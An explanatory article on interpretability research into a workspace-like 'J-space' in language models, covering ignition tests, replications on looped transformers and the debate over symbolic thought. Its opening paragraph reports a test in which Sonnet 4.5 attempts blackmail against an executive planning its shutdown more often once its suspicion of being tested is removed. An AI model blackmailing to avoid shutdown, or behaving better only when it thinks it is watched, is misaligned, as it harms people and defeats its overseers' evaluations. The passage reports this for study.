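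The method can also test whether suspicion of being tested causally affects a model's behavior, a question that the work on natural language autoencoders had left open. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model normally attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Removing a set of such words from J-space raised the number to 13 and reduced the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%.

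### Mixed inputs that settle on one reading

In the brain, according to global workspace theory, a perception enters the workspace suddenly and as a whole, an event called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by blending the input vectors of two countries:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They placed the blend in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", used 16 pairs of countries, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B (scored 0) towards its value for pure A (scored 1).

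In the early layers, the score rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. The lens becomes readable at the same depth. Because this measurement doesn't use the lens, it is good independent evidence that something changes there. Near the threshold, the model settled on one country in some sentences and the other country in others. A code that turns graded inputs into one of two states at least approximately meets the first criterion for a symbol, discrete identity. The attractor network described earlier does the same by design.

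### How J-space differs from a designed workspace

J-space plays a role like that of the small state in Bengio's consciousness prior, but nobody designed J-space. It also differs in several ways from the workspace that Goyal and colleagues built.

| | Designed workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | A few separate slots | Directions in the ordinary residual stream |
| How information enters | Modules compete to write | Any layer can add to it |
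| How information spreads | Every module reads the slots | Later layers read it, and some attention heads copy it to later positions |
| Capacity | The designer sets the number of slots | About 25 active vectors |
| What bypasses it | Each module's private state | Most of the activation |

Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules for the workspace to connect. They also found no recurrent broadcast, in which the workspace sends its contents back to the processes that supplied them, because information passes through a transformer's layers only once per token. They did find that J-space spreads information unusually widely. The MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best copied J-space between positions, the model reported a planted concept 9% of the time instead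 of 54%.

The findings are limited because the J-lens covers only concepts that a single token can name. In some layers, the MLPs amplified certain sparse autoencoder features more than they amplified J-lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

The figure of 25 also needs careful interpretation, because several vectors can express one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time, with one or two in any layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category "animal" through the words that belong to it.

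In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They are particularly struck that the workspace emerged from training, and suggest that brains and networks may converge on it because it solves the problem of flexible processing. They also note that the lens's scores are "spiky", with a few very high values, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols.

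Dehaene and Naccache have reservations about recurrence, capacity and the lack of dedicated units. In the brain, feedback loops keep the contents of the workspace active, and people can hold only three or four items in working memory. They acknowledge that a transformer's successive layers, and the text it writes and then rereads, may partly make up for the missing loops. The Anthropic team had not tested for ignition in an early draft of the paper, and added the test with blended inputs after Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of it. The two also proposed testing whether J-space can carry information across a delay. In preliminary results, removing J-space made it harder for the model to predict a word from one that came several words earlier, but not from the word immediately before.

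Dehaene and Naccache believe that consciousness consists of such functions. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI systems, distinguish access to information from subjective experience. They remain very uncertain whether language models have subjective experience.

### Adding recurrence

Some transformers have a form of recurrence because they run the same layers several times before producing a token. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiments on two of them, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs 48 layers four times, and in their tests Huginn ran a core of four layers 16 times. They also tested Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

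| Test | Claude models | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the swapped-in concept | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| One swap changes answers to different questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Swap changes answer to two-step question | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Model reports a planted concept | Most trials | Never | 31% | Never |

The Qwen results are valuable because they come from outside Anthropic and closely match the original on the first two tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of the findings on an open model. But Qwen never reported planted concepts, so the ability to do so may not be general. Huginn scored low on two of the tests partly because it often got the questions wrong even without a swap.

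Wang and Reid conclude that a workspace forms in both looped models, although neither simply stores its contents from one loop to the next. Ouro rebuilds them in every loop. Swapping one concept for another changed the answer in 21% of trials when done in the second loop alone and in 38% when done in all the remaining loops, because later loops often restored the original concept after a single swap. Huginn appears to hold a concept through all 16 runs, but it receives the original input again each time. When they cut off this input halfway through, the answer became unreadable within one run. Recurrence alone therefore did not create the lasting memory that feedback loops are supposed to provide in the brain.

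The three models seemed to hold only 0.7 to 2.4 words from a list. Wang and Reid compare this with about 25 in the original study, but 25 was the number of active vectors, and the figure for unrelated words was about six. Another way of counting roughly doubled the results for all three models. Wang and Reid accept that these numbers measure how much the lens can detect rather than how much the models can remember. They also warn that the lens measures only what affects the output, so it cannot detect a concept that a model holds but isn't using.

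### The dispute over symbols

Researchers published two opposing accounts in 2025 of what modern networks mean for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks now show the abilities that researchers once treated as signs of symbols in the mind. These networks combine familiar parts, produce new structures and can learn rules from a few examples. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such abilities no longer show that human thought is symbolic. They think symbols are still useful for describing the problems that minds solve, but networks may better describe how minds solve them.

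Woydt and colleagues, in their paper on Fodor and Pylyshyn's legacy, argue that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity. They re-examined Lake and Baroni's method, which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues also use as part of their case. The errors Woydt and colleagues found weaken that piece of evidence, but we can infer little from them about large language models, whose training is far more varied.

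For those models, the evidence on behavior favors Griffiths and colleagues. Llama applied its rule to arbitrary words 95% of the time, and GPT-OSS was right more than 90% of the time on five of its six tasks and 76% of the time on the sixth, syllogisms. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge some unsystematic behavior. For example, misspellings or unusual capitalization could lead models to answer dangerous requests unsafely. In 2025 they still saw a gap between networks and people, but it was smaller than ever before, and they note that people are not perfectly systematic either.

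The evidence from inside the models complicates their conclusion. If networks succeed by forming variables and binding words to roles, their success doesn't show that thought can do without symbols. Yang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, arguing that their results partly vindicate the old claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned. The two groups overlap, since Webb helped write both papers, and McCoy is an author of both the 2025 article and the August 2026 study. They disagree largely about whether an approximate, learned symbol system counts as symbolic.

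Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about a network makes it systematic. Li and Webb's results partly support this, because the same transformer formed a shared variable with some training data but not with other data. But on two small tasks, variables formed reliably with diverse data across repeated runs and very different architectures, which is close to the reliable training method that Woydt and colleagues asked for. Systematic behavior in these networks is therefore not accidental, although it depends on the training data rather than the architecture.

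People seem to need much less data than large models. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that children learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens. Networks trained on as little data as children get have much weaker language skills. A built-in bottleneck could help most when data is this limited, but so far its advantage has been large only on small relational tasks, and it was modest in the BabyLM experiments.
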